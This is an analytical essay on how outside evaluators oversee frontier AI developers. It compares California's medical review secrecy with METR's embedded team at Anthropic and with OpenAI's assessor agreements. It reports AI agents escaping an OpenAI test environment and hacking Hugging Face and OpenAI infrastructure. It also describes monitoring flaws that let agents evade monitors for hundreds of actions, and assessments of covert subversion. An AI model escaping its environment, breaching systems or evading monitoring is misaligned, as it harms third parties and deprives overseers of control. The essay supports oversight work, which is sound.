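Both sides of the industry filed amicus briefs, which are arguments from organisations that are not parties to a case. The California Workers' Compensation Institute (CWCI), the insurers' and employers' research institute, argued for secrecy in *Zuniga*. *Amicus Curiae Brief by California Workers' Compensation Institute*, from June 2016, quotes the state official in charge of the programme, who wanted to protect reviewers from "potential retaliation, harassment, or other forms of influence or backlash". As evidence of this danger, CWCI reported that a speaker at a meeting of workers' attorneys had announced a social media campaign against physician reviewers, and it cited a blog post that recommended using reviewers' names.

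This is evidence of a plan to pressure reviewers, but the institute named no reviewer who had suffered retaliation or changed a decision out of fear. Workers often know who their utilization review physicians are, as Stevens did, so those physicians would be a natural comparison, but the brief contains no evidence about their experience. On the other hand, secrecy may be why there were no incidents to report. Physicians who gain nothing from the outcome of a case also have little reason to put up with a public campaign over it.

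The institute mentioned only pressure from the workers' side, as might be expected of an organisation that represents insurers. Insurers could also put pressure on reviewers, for example by offering paid work to lenient ones and withholding it from others, but this is hard to do if they don't know who decided against them. Where one side has much more money than the other, this risk is a better argument for secrecy than the one the institute gave.

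Capurro (2014) argued the other side in *Stevens* on behalf of workers' attorneys. In *Application of California Applicants' Attorneys Association to File Amicus Curiae Brief*, he called the right of appeal "wholly illusory" because a worker has to prove fraud, bias or a conflict of interest without a hearing to gather evidence, and must rely on the review organisation's own declaration that no conflict exists. He considered even the right to appeal a plain factual error meaningless, because everything a reviewer decides is a matter of medical expertise.

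He was wrong about factual error, because the court in Zuniga overturned three refusals without learning any reviewer's name. The Stevens remand shows that legal errors can be found the same way. The facts, the law and the reviewer's reasoning are all written down, so a worker can check them without knowing who the reviewer was.

Capurro was right about conflicts of interest and largely right about bias. The judges in *Zuniga* said that bias might show in the text of a review, for instance if the reviewer generalised about patients of a certain age or race. But a careful reviewer would avoid writing such things, and a habit of treating some patients more harshly would show only across many cases. The review organisation's policies describe how it screens reviewers for financial ties, but a worker can't learn from them whether the screening failed in a particular case. Ramirez could allege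 only that his reviewer "may have been" biased or conflicted. He needed the reviewer's name to find evidence, and without evidence he had no ground of appeal.

A footnote in CWCI's own brief offers the start of a remedy. It mentions a unique identification number for reviewers, which the state official could use for audits when a genuine question arises. Comparing two numbers would have answered Zuniga's question without revealing a name. If the state published the numbers with the decisions, researchers could also follow one reviewer's record across cases, though someone might identify the reviewer from many decisions and a description of their qualifications. The brief gives no example of an audit that used the numbers.

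### How much of the reasoning applies outside workers' compensation

Stevens also brought claims under California's constitution, which failed for a reason specific to workers' compensation. A clause dating back to a 1911 vote gives the legislature power over this field "unlimited by any provision of this Constitution". The California Court of Appeal held that the clause overrides the state's guarantees of due process and separation of powers. The legislature had also declared that independent medical review was necessary, and the judges would not second-guess it. A California law that set up secret, binding reviews of AI developers would have no such clause to support it, so it would have to satisfy the state's ordinary constitutional guarantees.

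The federal reasoning is more general because it rests on written reasons, repeated opportunities to submit evidence and more than one layer of review, none of which is specific to injured workers. In *Stevens*, the judges drew on a 2008 decision that had upheld the health-plan version of independent medical review under the same federal test. But that decision concerned patients' access to the documents an insurer submits, not reviewers' names. The *Stevens* judges approved the process "in its entirety", so a scheme that copied the secrecy and the narrow appeal, but gave the losing side little chance to submit evidence or learn the reasons, could not rely on the ruling.

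The highest courts have not endorsed it either. The California Supreme Court and the US Supreme Court both declined to hear Stevens's case in 2016, and the state court declined Ramirez's in 2017, but a refusal to hear a case is not a ruling on its merits. Capurro cited an older California decision that went the other way. In *Bayscene* (1993), judges struck down a law that forced private parties into binding arbitration and allowed appeals only for fraud, corruption or other misconduct by the arbitrator. The *Stevens* opinion does not discuss *Bayscene*, which may be the closer precedent for making a private reviewer's decision binding on an unwilling company.

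## METR and Accenture inside Anthropic

Anthropic voluntarily invited outside evaluators into its offices and negotiated the terms. California law, by contrast, requires insurers to accept an outside reviewer. Since October 2026, a METR team has worked at Anthropic with nearly the same access as an employee. This is the first ongoing embedded assessment of a frontier developer; earlier ones lasted days or weeks.

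### From a pilot to a standing team

The first trial was METR's three-week test of Anthropic's agent monitoring in March. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026), written mostly by researchers at GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, counts it as the first embedded assessment of any frontier developer's internal systems. The paper treats the pilot as evidence that such work is feasible and useful, but notes that it was small, with one person examining part of one company's monitoring.

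A company usually wants to hear about weaknesses in its defences, because it can fix them. The pilot therefore showed little about how Anthropic would treat a conclusion it disliked.

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay asking the industry to improve its models more slowly. The first step in his plan was embedded evaluators, and he committed Anthropic to them whatever its competitors did. According to Reuters, he said outsiders should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI promised "editorial independence" a few days later.

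Two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that Anthropic and OpenAI had privately sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, and that as late as 5 October the companies still wanted strict editorial control. The companies worried that evaluators working inside one developer could carry its secrets to a rival. One of the sources said the measures under discussion included having the developer's employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed.

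Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, criteria, conclusions and what they published. The sources could still be right about other evaluators or an earlier stage of the talks. Reuters also saw an existing contract under which evaluators could not publish confidential information without the developer's consent, so the demand for control was at least in line with past practice.

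In September the AI Evaluator Forum, the evaluators' association behind the AEF-1 standard, published an open letter calling for independent control of findings, broad access, and protection from retaliation as minimum conditions. More than 200 researchers signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. On 14 October METR asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. Anthropic announced its terms the next day. It is not publicly known whether the letter, the press attention or the White House accord influenced the company.

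### The terms with METR

Six METR employees now have office space at Anthropic, company hardware and access to internal systems, according to *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story published by NDTV. A standing team faces much less pressure from short deadlines because it does not have to fit its work into the few days before a launch, as SecureBio did when it tested Astra. It can also return to a problem after the company claims to have fixed it.

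Six people may still be too few. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argued that the team would spend most of its capacity keeping up with internal reviews, training documents and incident reports. He has no inside knowledge of the arrangement, but any small audit team faces this problem and may lack the time to read every relevant document, even if the developer hides nothing.

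The team has roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment staff. The French technology site Clubic reports that Anthropic encourages employees to share information with the team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risks. This arrangement makes it harder for the company to steer an evaluation by handing over information piece by piece. Someone with a staff account can come across a problem that an outsider would not know to ask about.

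However, employees know much that isn't written down, and they have to be willing to share it. An employee who doubts a safety decision is less likely to tell an evaluator if a manager is in the room. METR had asked for private interviews for this reason, but neither Clubic nor Reuters lists them among the agreed terms.

Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture are off limits. Anthropic excludes architecture because METR's evaluators may also work for other companies. According to Clubic, Anthropic says it will generally try to share architectural details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it, so Anthropic still decides which of these details METR may see. Architecture can matter for safety, for instance if a new design lets a model do more of its reasoning in a form that people cannot read. Excluding legally privileged information is ordinary, but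 a company's lawyers often run the internal inquiry after an incident, and METR might then have to reconstruct events from the logs.

Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about the level of risk, about incidents or about the company's practices, which removes the most direct way to suppress a finding. METR lacked this protection until recently. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) came out on 20 October under older terms, which let Anthropic veto the whole review or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions during the company's review of the draft.

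That counts in Anthropic's favour, but even an unused veto can affect a report, because the writers know about it from the first draft. Under the new terms, they no longer have to worry that the company will block publication. Anthropic will presumably still see drafts, since it has to read them to request redactions, and it can argue over wording then.

The company may require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, so it cannot remove a sentence merely because it is embarrassing. The strength of this protection depends on the categories. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* gives customer data, privileged material and details of architecture as examples. METR has little access to these, so readers would lose little if they were redacted. Readers would lose far more if a category covered training methods or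 computing power, both of which Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names as commercially sensitive. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that the information a developer wants to protect can also be the information that shows how dangerous a model is.

If METR thinks the redactions go too far, it may say so publicly without revealing what is missing, so Anthropic risks public criticism if it redacts too much. But METR cannot restore the missing text, and no outside person rules on whether a passage belonged to one of the agreed categories.

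The embedded team works separately from the rest of METR. Even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects have no access to the team's work, and the team has signed binding agreements. The separation mainly protects Anthropic's secrets. It may also help the evaluators a little, because colleagues whose projects depend on Anthropic's goodwill cannot read the team's drafts and so cannot easily soften them.

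But it does not protect METR from the consequences of a harsh report. Anthropic knows who the six are and which organisation employs them, and METR still needs the company for its other work, such as testing new models before release. The agreements also leave some legal risk if the two sides disagree about whether a passage is confidential.

Under the policy in METR's *Featured Research*, Anthropic pays no fee for the assessment. Some critics, including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, still consider METR too close to Anthropic because both have roots in the AI safety movement. A ban on payment does not address shared beliefs or friendships, and months in the same office will probably create more friendships. But people who worry about AI risk also have a reason to report it when they find it. Shared beliefs could therefore make METR too trusting of Anthropic's intentions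 even if it remains strict about the models.

### What METR published in November

Anthropic's announcement is recent, and METR's list of updates showed no report from the embedded team by late November. The team may still have published one, because the list is incomplete. For example, it omits a major METR report on Anthropic from 5 November, which shows how a redaction right can affect an evaluation.

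In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR investigated how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. The investigation took 11 weeks and drew on staff interviews and test scores of unreleased models. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that scores on a combined index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

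Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from this report, a much broader right than in the October terms. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, and it used its right to disclose the redactions. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but warned that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

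Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who leads much of Anthropic's safety work, defended the decision in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. But he argued that the details were commercially sensitive, and that publishing them could show other developers how to go faster, which would make the risks worse. He also said the project had begun well before the embedded assessment and was separate from it.

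His argument about a roadmap has some merit, because a method for speeding up AI research is useful to anyone who reads it. The argument is also convenient for Anthropic, whose commercial interest and stated safety concern favour the same redactions. Outsiders cannot see the redacted passages, so they cannot tell which reason applied to each one.

The loss matters more because the evidence was ambiguous. METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were uncertain about them. Without the full evidence, other specialists must trust METR's view instead of forming their own. Cotra (2026) had warned against relying on this kind of trust six weeks earlier, in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. She argued that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control, and that developers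 do not make standardised claims an auditor could verify. In her view, safety standards cannot develop if everyone has to rely on opaque judgement.

The evaluators at Anthropic are known, but the public cannot see much of their evidence. California's medical reviews keep the reviewer's identity secret while letting both sides see the evidence and the reasoning.

METR still published conclusions that differed from Anthropic's. On the same day, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's models of mid-July had been low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The disagreement matters because such a threshold is supposed to trigger action before the danger arrives.

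It is some evidence that METR doesn't just say what Anthropic wants to hear. The acceleration report is weaker evidence. It was in tension with Amodei's call for a slowdown, but Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors may like to hear that a company is improving its products twice as fast as before.

### Accenture and the newer evaluators

METR has the best terms that Anthropic offers. The company is developing three tiers of access, and other evaluators start lower down.

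| Tier | Access | Publication | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Narrow investigations, with whatever access Anthropic grants | Needs Anthropic's approval | SecureBio |
| 2 | More information | No approval needed; redactions that the evaluator can publicly dispute | None named |
| 3 | Close to that of an employee | As in tier 2 | METR |

SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio wider access and publication rights after the review.

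Anthropic reasonably wants to check that a new partner can keep secrets and has the necessary skills before giving it access to its systems. But this means SecureBio is writing its report for the company that will then decide whether to give it more access. Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know, explicitly or implicitly, that their privileged access "comes at a cost".

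The approval right is harder to justify than the limits on access. Anthropic told Reuters that it reserves the right to comment on and approve new evaluators' reports while they learn how its models work and the two sides establish a relationship. Anthropic could correct an evaluator's misunderstandings through comments and protect secrets through redactions. The approval right also lets it block a report that is accurate and contains no secrets, which is hard to reconcile with Amodei's promise that evaluators would publish key findings without editorial control.

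Faculty, a British AI company that Accenture bought this year, is one of these newer evaluators. In September Anthropic announced Faculty as its first embedded evaluator, before the two companies had worked out what Faculty would see or how it would report. Faculty plans to simulate attacks, test Anthropic's safeguards and evaluate whether the models behave as intended. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that evaluators are only useful if people can trust their reports.

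Anthropic says that evaluators should hold no equity in the developer and should not depend on it financially or operationally, yet it pays Accenture directly for the first phase of the work. By saying that the government or a dedicated fund should eventually cover the cost, Anthropic effectively admits that the present arrangement is not ideal.

Accenture is large enough to survive losing one client. Its fees from Anthropic could well fall below 5 percent of its revenue, the threshold above which California treats a medical reviewer's financial tie as material. But Accenture has other ties to Anthropic. Each company plans to invest at least a billion dollars over five years in AI safety testing and safeguards. NPR reported that Accenture also helps promote Anthropic's tools to large companies. A damaging report from Faculty would therefore hurt a product that its parent company, Accenture,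 helps to sell.

This conflict would remain even if a public fund paid for the evaluation, so an independence rule has to cover all business between the two groups, not only the evaluation fee.

### How the terms compare with outside standards

A standing team can easily meet the AEF-1 standard's minimum of 20 working days, and METR's 11-week study of acceleration also exceeded it. But AEF-1 sets minimum conditions for evaluations in general, and an embedded team with plenty of time could still face pressure over what it writes.

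The evaluators' open letter is more demanding. Apart from the redactions, METR's terms nearly meet the letter's first condition, that evaluators independently control their findings. Newer evaluators lack this control because of the approval right. METR also has the broad access that the letter calls for, with three exceptions, whereas an evaluator in the lowest tier gets only what Anthropic chooses to provide. On protection from retaliation, neither Clubic nor Reuters reports any term that would stop Anthropic from cutting an evaluator's access, tokens or future work after a report it disliked.

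Charnock and colleagues recommend, more specifically, that evaluators have the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments or as senior alignment researchers. They say developers should grant requests for further access unless they have a specific reason to refuse, and should explain any refusal. METR's basic access meets this recommendation. The exclusion of model architecture fits it less well, because METR would have to show that the stakes justify disclosure, whereas the recommendation would have the developer justify withholding the information.

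They want detailed public reports at least every three months, with the supporting evidence, the main uncertainties and any recommendations the developer has not yet acted on. The developer should see each report in advance and have a narrow right to redact sensitive information. The evaluator should keep editorial control and state whether the redactions affect its conclusions. Anthropic's terms with METR largely follow this design. On a quarterly schedule, the embedded team's first report would be due by mid-January 2027.

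The largest gap is in what happens after a warning. Charnock and colleagues recommend that each developer make a senior employee formally accountable for responding to findings. Serious or unresolved concerns should go to the board or another oversight body, which at Anthropic could be its Long-Term Benefit Trust. The developer should also publish which recommendations it will adopt and report its progress. As embedded assessments mature, the most serious cases should go to a government body if nothing else has worked.

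The reported terms contain no such procedure. METR can publish a warning, but Anthropic has no stated duty to answer it and still decides what to do. Publication may also be too slow for an urgent danger, or impossible if the evidence falls into a redacted category. A confidential route to the board or to a regulator would help most in those cases.

### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic justifies the arrangement by comparing it to bank supervision, though it concedes that the parallel is imperfect. A large bank understands its own risks better than any outsider, so regulators place examiners inside it to spot dangerous risk-taking before it harms the public. Similarly, Anthropic argues that it can show evaluators safety evidence it cannot publish, and they can tell the public what they conclude. Some of that evidence would help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive.

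Krell thinks it works against the company. He points out that large banks have teams of resident examiners, with rotating staff and decades of experience to draw on. He considers six researchers at one developer to be still a pilot. Rotation matters because examiners who stay in one place may start to see things as their hosts do. Rotation would be harder to arrange for AI, where few people have the skills and a newcomer would need time to learn the company's systems.

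The more important difference is legal authority. A bank examiner works for the government under a federal statute, and a bank that dislikes the examiner's conclusions cannot remove the examiner. Anthropic chose METR and gave it access voluntarily. None of the accounts of the terms mentions a fixed period, a notice requirement or any limit on Anthropic's right to end the arrangement. METR could leave in protest and say why, and an abrupt dismissal would look bad for a company that has promoted its openness so heavily. This gives METR some protection, though it depends on how much the public and investors care at the time.

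Unlike a bank examiner, whose findings are normally confidential, METR can tell the public what it thinks of Anthropic's risks. But a bank examiner can rely on a regulator with the power to order changes. METR has only its right to publish, and only for as long as Anthropic lets it stay or it still has something to report. Some critics cited by Tom's Hardware conclude from the history of accounting scandals that the state should regulate developers itself instead of relying on private auditors. A less drastic change would keep the evaluators private but take away the developer's power to dismiss them.

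## OpenAI's outside assessors and the dispute over their access

OpenAI also admits outside assessors voluntarily and negotiates the terms with them, but it has given them less access than Anthropic gives METR. In the summer of 2026 it gave three researchers a few days to investigate a security breach. Around the start of October it dismissed the employee who had been their main technical contact, along with two colleagues. In November it signed agreements with four organisations, and within three weeks a senior researcher at one of them publicly complained about that organisation's access.

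### Six days on site

In July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped from an OpenAI test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI then let three outsiders study the agents' logs: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who worked as a METR contractor. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026), published on 26 August, describes the terms they worked under.

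The original plan was a single two-day visit at the end of July. The researchers then sent OpenAI a report with questions about how the company had put the data together, and OpenAI invited them back for 5 and 6 August. Their second report pointed out that the data was incomplete. OpenAI hosted them again on 15 and 16 August and gave them a fuller set of transcripts.

Cotra told the New York Times that the team's view of the incident had "changed in big ways" over the six days (republished by The Indian Express as *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*). The team learned how the agents had organised themselves only on the last day, so a report written after the first visit would probably have got this wrong.

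The researchers could read the logs only in OpenAI's offices, where they stayed until ten at night. There were more than a thousand extremely long transcripts, too many for three people to read in that time, so the researchers had AI systems do much of the reading. Wijk, METR's chief scientist, found that these systems too readily accepted the rogue agents' own reasoning.

OpenAI also set the scope, which covered 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts the team read dated from 7 July or later. The team did not examine earlier incidents during training, the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, the company's internal investigation or its plans to fix the problem. Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, thought the infrastructure compromise was probably more important than the part his colleague had studied, both for judging the incident's severity and for knowing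 whether OpenAI was fixing the problem. OpenAI's own report covered the whole two months in less depth. METR did not see that report before publication or check its claims, so the public has only the company's account of most of the incident.

METR had asked for much more. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wanted outside investigators to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data, so they could trace misbehaviour to its causes. At OpenAI, the team did run experiments, but the training incidents were out of scope, so it could better describe what the agents did than explain why OpenAI's training had produced agents that behaved this way.

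Under its usual policy, METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, and it estimated that it had spent about $400,000 in credits on the investigation. OpenAI thus supplied both the evidence and the model access used to analyse it. Without the credits and unusually high usage limits, three people could hardly have analysed that much material in six days.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information, except for a general description of the scope and terms. METR stated at the front of the report that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions, except in places METR had marked. One marked restriction limited quotation of the agents' written reasoning. METR's private report included more than a hundred verbatim excerpts, but OpenAI allowed only thirty in the public one, and METR paraphrased some of the others.

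The company also commented on matters other than secrets, and the researchers changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response. They disclosed in a footnote that worry about discouraging developers from inviting investigators in future had influenced "judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction. They stood by their substantive claims. Evaluators rarely admit to this kind of influence in the report it affected. The footnote is better evidence of implicit pressure than any outsider's suspicion, though readers still cannot tell which passages would otherwise have been harsher.

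During the same weeks, METR and Redwood did a second job at OpenAI under stricter terms. Each sent one researcher to test the company's internal monitoring of its agents, from 21 July to 11 August. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the two were accompanied on site and worked on OpenAI devices that never left the building. They found several vulnerabilities, one of which could have let agents evade monitoring for hundreds of actions. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary. The company could redact sensitive information from the summary, and this time the evaluators could not independently disclose the redactions. OpenAI said it had since patched every flaw affecting its working safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this.

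### The October dismissals

Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation. OpenAI dismissed him around the start of October, together with Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. All three worked on safety teams and had publicly voiced concern about the direction of AI development.

OpenAI says the three researchers broke clear rules on handling sensitive information. Its research leaders wrote in a 9 October statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, that an internal investigation had found a breach of trust going beyond what the three had described. They denied that the company had ever fired anyone for raising safety concerns, and declined to give details because they generally keep employment matters private. OpenAI also told NPR, in a statement carried in KJZZ's *Fired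 OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), that the three had violated policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group.

The three researchers give different accounts of what OpenAI told them. In a post quoted in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that the only reason he heard for his firing was how he had communicated with METR. He said nobody told him what he had said or done wrong, and he received nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He suspects the real reason was his repeated warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

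Balesni says OpenAI told him in his exit call that it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. Wang says OpenAI dismissed her for opening an executive's email. She said she had access to the inbox from earlier recruiting work, had asked the IT department to remove that access, opened the message by mistake and told the executive immediately.

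On 8 October they published a joint letter to OpenAI's board members and safety committees. According to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, they wrote that they had discussed and coordinated their outside contacts with board members and senior executives. They also denied being the source of a press report about new OpenAI model designs that are harder to monitor. They called the breach unprecedented and said the company made up its internal policies as the investigation went along. If that is right, an employee who followed accepted practice in July could have been judged in September under rules that did not exist when they acted.

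Two weeks later, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's security staff had asked the researchers to unlock their personal phones, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026). The staff found that some of the researchers had used disappearing messages in chats with Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. OpenAI regarded Signal as unapproved but said its use was not the only reason for the dismissals. A company can fairly object to staff discussing a live security investigation in disappearing messages. But the use of Signal doesn't show that anyone passed on a secret, and OpenAI's public statement did not mention Signal.

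OpenAI had not said publicly what information was involved, who received it or which rule the three had broken. METR, which would know what Korbak told it, declined to comment on the dismissals. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether contact with evaluators was the offence, led OpenAI to discover a different offence, or was a pretext for the dismissals.

### Why evaluators need employees who feel free to talk

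During the August visits, the Hugging Face team needed OpenAI's staff to explain how they had built the datasets and to collect more data. The team had also assumed that "PHASEONE", a word that recurred in the agents' messages, referred to a stage of a project. On the third visit, they learned that it was part of an agent's name. Someone who works with a system every day can often correct such a mistake quickly, and can also mention logs that the assessors hadn't thought to request.

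Employees take a risk when they do this, because they have to judge on the spot what they may reveal. After the dismissals, Balesni wrote in a post quoted by CNBC that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their phones for messages to outsiders. He has an interest in the dispute, and nobody has measured how widespread the fear is. But the fear would be sensible even if OpenAI was entirely right about the three. An employee who hears that METR's main contact lost his job over information handling, without learning what he did, cannot tell what is allowed, so the safest course is to say less. The evaluator would not notice, because a warning that an employee withholds leaves no trace in the logs.

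In their letter, the dismissed researchers asked OpenAI to write down how employees may work with outside safety organisations and to keep its promise to embed outside assessors. A research leader told staff that OpenAI "strongly" agreed with the letter's recommendations. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz called clear and good rules on working with outside organisations a key early test of whether the company meant what it said (*OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*).

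### The four agreements of 16 November

OpenAI reached agreements in mid-November with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. OpenAI promised them some of the internal resources its own researchers use, including source code, training data, monitoring systems and checkpoints (saved versions of a model from different points in its training), according to the announcement quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Each assessor would get what its evaluation needed.

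Apollo has disclosed the most about its terms. Six of its staff are to work inside OpenAI for four months and examine whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions. OpenAI's announcement, as quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, divides this into four claims for Apollo to assess:

1. Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.
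2. Strong tests and deliberate attacks do not bring out such behaviour.
3. Models have not attempted it while OpenAI's staff were using them internally.
4. If a model reasoned its way to subversion, OpenAI would be able to detect the reasoning.

Apollo will publish one report on training incentives and another on the remaining questions. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, Apollo's access is limited to agreed claims, particular models and set periods. OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property, but it has agreed not to withhold or redact anything merely because it is unfavourable. OpenAI may ask Apollo to leave out confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, and Apollo may explain how the omission affects what readers can check.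 METR's terms at Anthropic are stricter about redactions, limiting them to categories fixed in advance.

The most unusual rule covers Apollo's conversations with OpenAI employees. OpenAI selects the staff who may discuss confidential matters with Apollo, although Apollo can suggest names, and formal conversations must be documented. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from these discussions unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

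There are good reasons for such a rule. Employees misremember things, and the company can later be held to an attestation. Authorised staff also know that they are allowed to talk, whereas Korbak's colleagues could not be sure of that in October. But if an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was off for part of a training run, and the logs don't show it, Apollo has to ask OpenAI to confirm it. OpenAI then knows that one of a small group of authorised employees raised the point, and an engineer who foresees this may keep quiet. Letting staff speak to assessors in confidence would deal with the problem, but no account of the agreement mentions a way to do so.

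METR's agreement covers two assessments. In the first, METR looks for misaligned behaviour, or behaviour the developer did not intend, in OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its answers or actions. METR may sample the model's checkpoints, read the training and monitoring records, and set its own priorities within the agreed access. METR and OpenAI had reached only preliminary agreement on the second assessment, another test of OpenAI's monitoring. In a footnote quoted by Mother Jones, OpenAI conceded that the alignment work would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed in October. METR had said that assessors should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee who studies similar questions.

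Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, using models, safety documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance. Goodfire will analyse models' internals during training to find faults and fix them. OpenAI promises Goodfire "deep access", without defining the term, and describes OpenAI's researchers as the main audience for the results. Mowshowitz considers Goodfire's arrangement close to contract work, or what the Frontier Model Forum calls supplementation. Mowshowitz also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but an assessor whose client may want to buy it has a financial interest that ordinary assessors lack.

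| | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Whether models could covertly subvert their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI would notice | Misaligned behaviour in the largest reinforcement learning run; a further test of monitoring | Gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests | Analysis of model internals during training |
| Team and duration | Six people, four months | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
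| Payment | Not reported | Not reported; its standing policy rules out a fee | Not reported | Not reported |
| Access to staff | OpenAI selects; Apollo may suggest | Not reported | Researchers approved in advance | Not reported |
| Publication | Two reports, with redactions of confidential information | Not reported | Not reported | Will publish findings as the work goes on |
| Information from employees | Needs OpenAI's attestation or independent confirmation | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |

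The gaps in the table matter because readers of METR's eventual report will want to know whether OpenAI could redact it and on what grounds. The most important gap is payment. Apollo's published norms call for clients to pay a fair market price, so OpenAI may well be paying Apollo, but no press account of the agreements confirms it.

Mother Jones reports that in many cases OpenAI must also approve each member of an assessor's team, but doesn't specify which assessors this applies to. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, so it is not neutral, though its account of Apollo's terms matches other accounts. A developer has to screen people who will see its most valuable secrets. But the same power would let it reject someone because it disliked their last report, and if it doesn't have to give reasons, nobody outside the company could tell whether it rejected them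 for that or for security.

### Less than employee-like access

On 12 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised to match Anthropic's commitment and give independent evaluators access like an employee's. An employee on a safety team can ask a colleague in another department a question, follow an unexpected result into a different model's records and look at last year's data. Apollo's terms reportedly restrict all three. Transluce said at the outset that its access was not comparable to an employee's.

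OpenAI linked the agreements to the White House accord of late September and, as Mowshowitz points out, did not mention Altman's pledge. The accord committed companies to working with an independent assessor, a much easier promise to keep than Altman's. Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements, since no law required them, but thought OpenAI appeared to be retreating from the stronger commitment. OpenAI calls the agreements a first phase and says further embedded work will follow. If later phases brought the access Altman described, OpenAI would have kept his pledge, though late.

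OpenAI also had more to lose from a frank report than in September. In the week of the announcement, California sued the company, and its attorney general described the Hugging Face breach as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. Anything an assessor publishes about OpenAI's safeguards could become evidence in that case. This may make the company's lawyers more cautious about access, although no one at OpenAI has given it as a reason.

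### Apollo's complaint and OpenAI's reply

In early December Alexander Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote on social media that OpenAI had interpreted Apollo's assessment as covering only one part of one model's training. TechCrunch reported the dispute on 4 December, and the news site Infobae summarised both sides. Outside experts told TechCrunch that this limit would prevent Apollo from credibly judging whether OpenAI's systems act as their creators intend.

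Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access the company planned to give. He said the assessors had access to OpenAI's largest training run so far, along with transcripts, monitors and contact with staff, and that Apollo could ask for more. He was disappointed by what he saw as an attempt to influence decisions while talks were still open. Chen confirmed that the run had used more computing power than any other reinforcement learning run in OpenAI's history.

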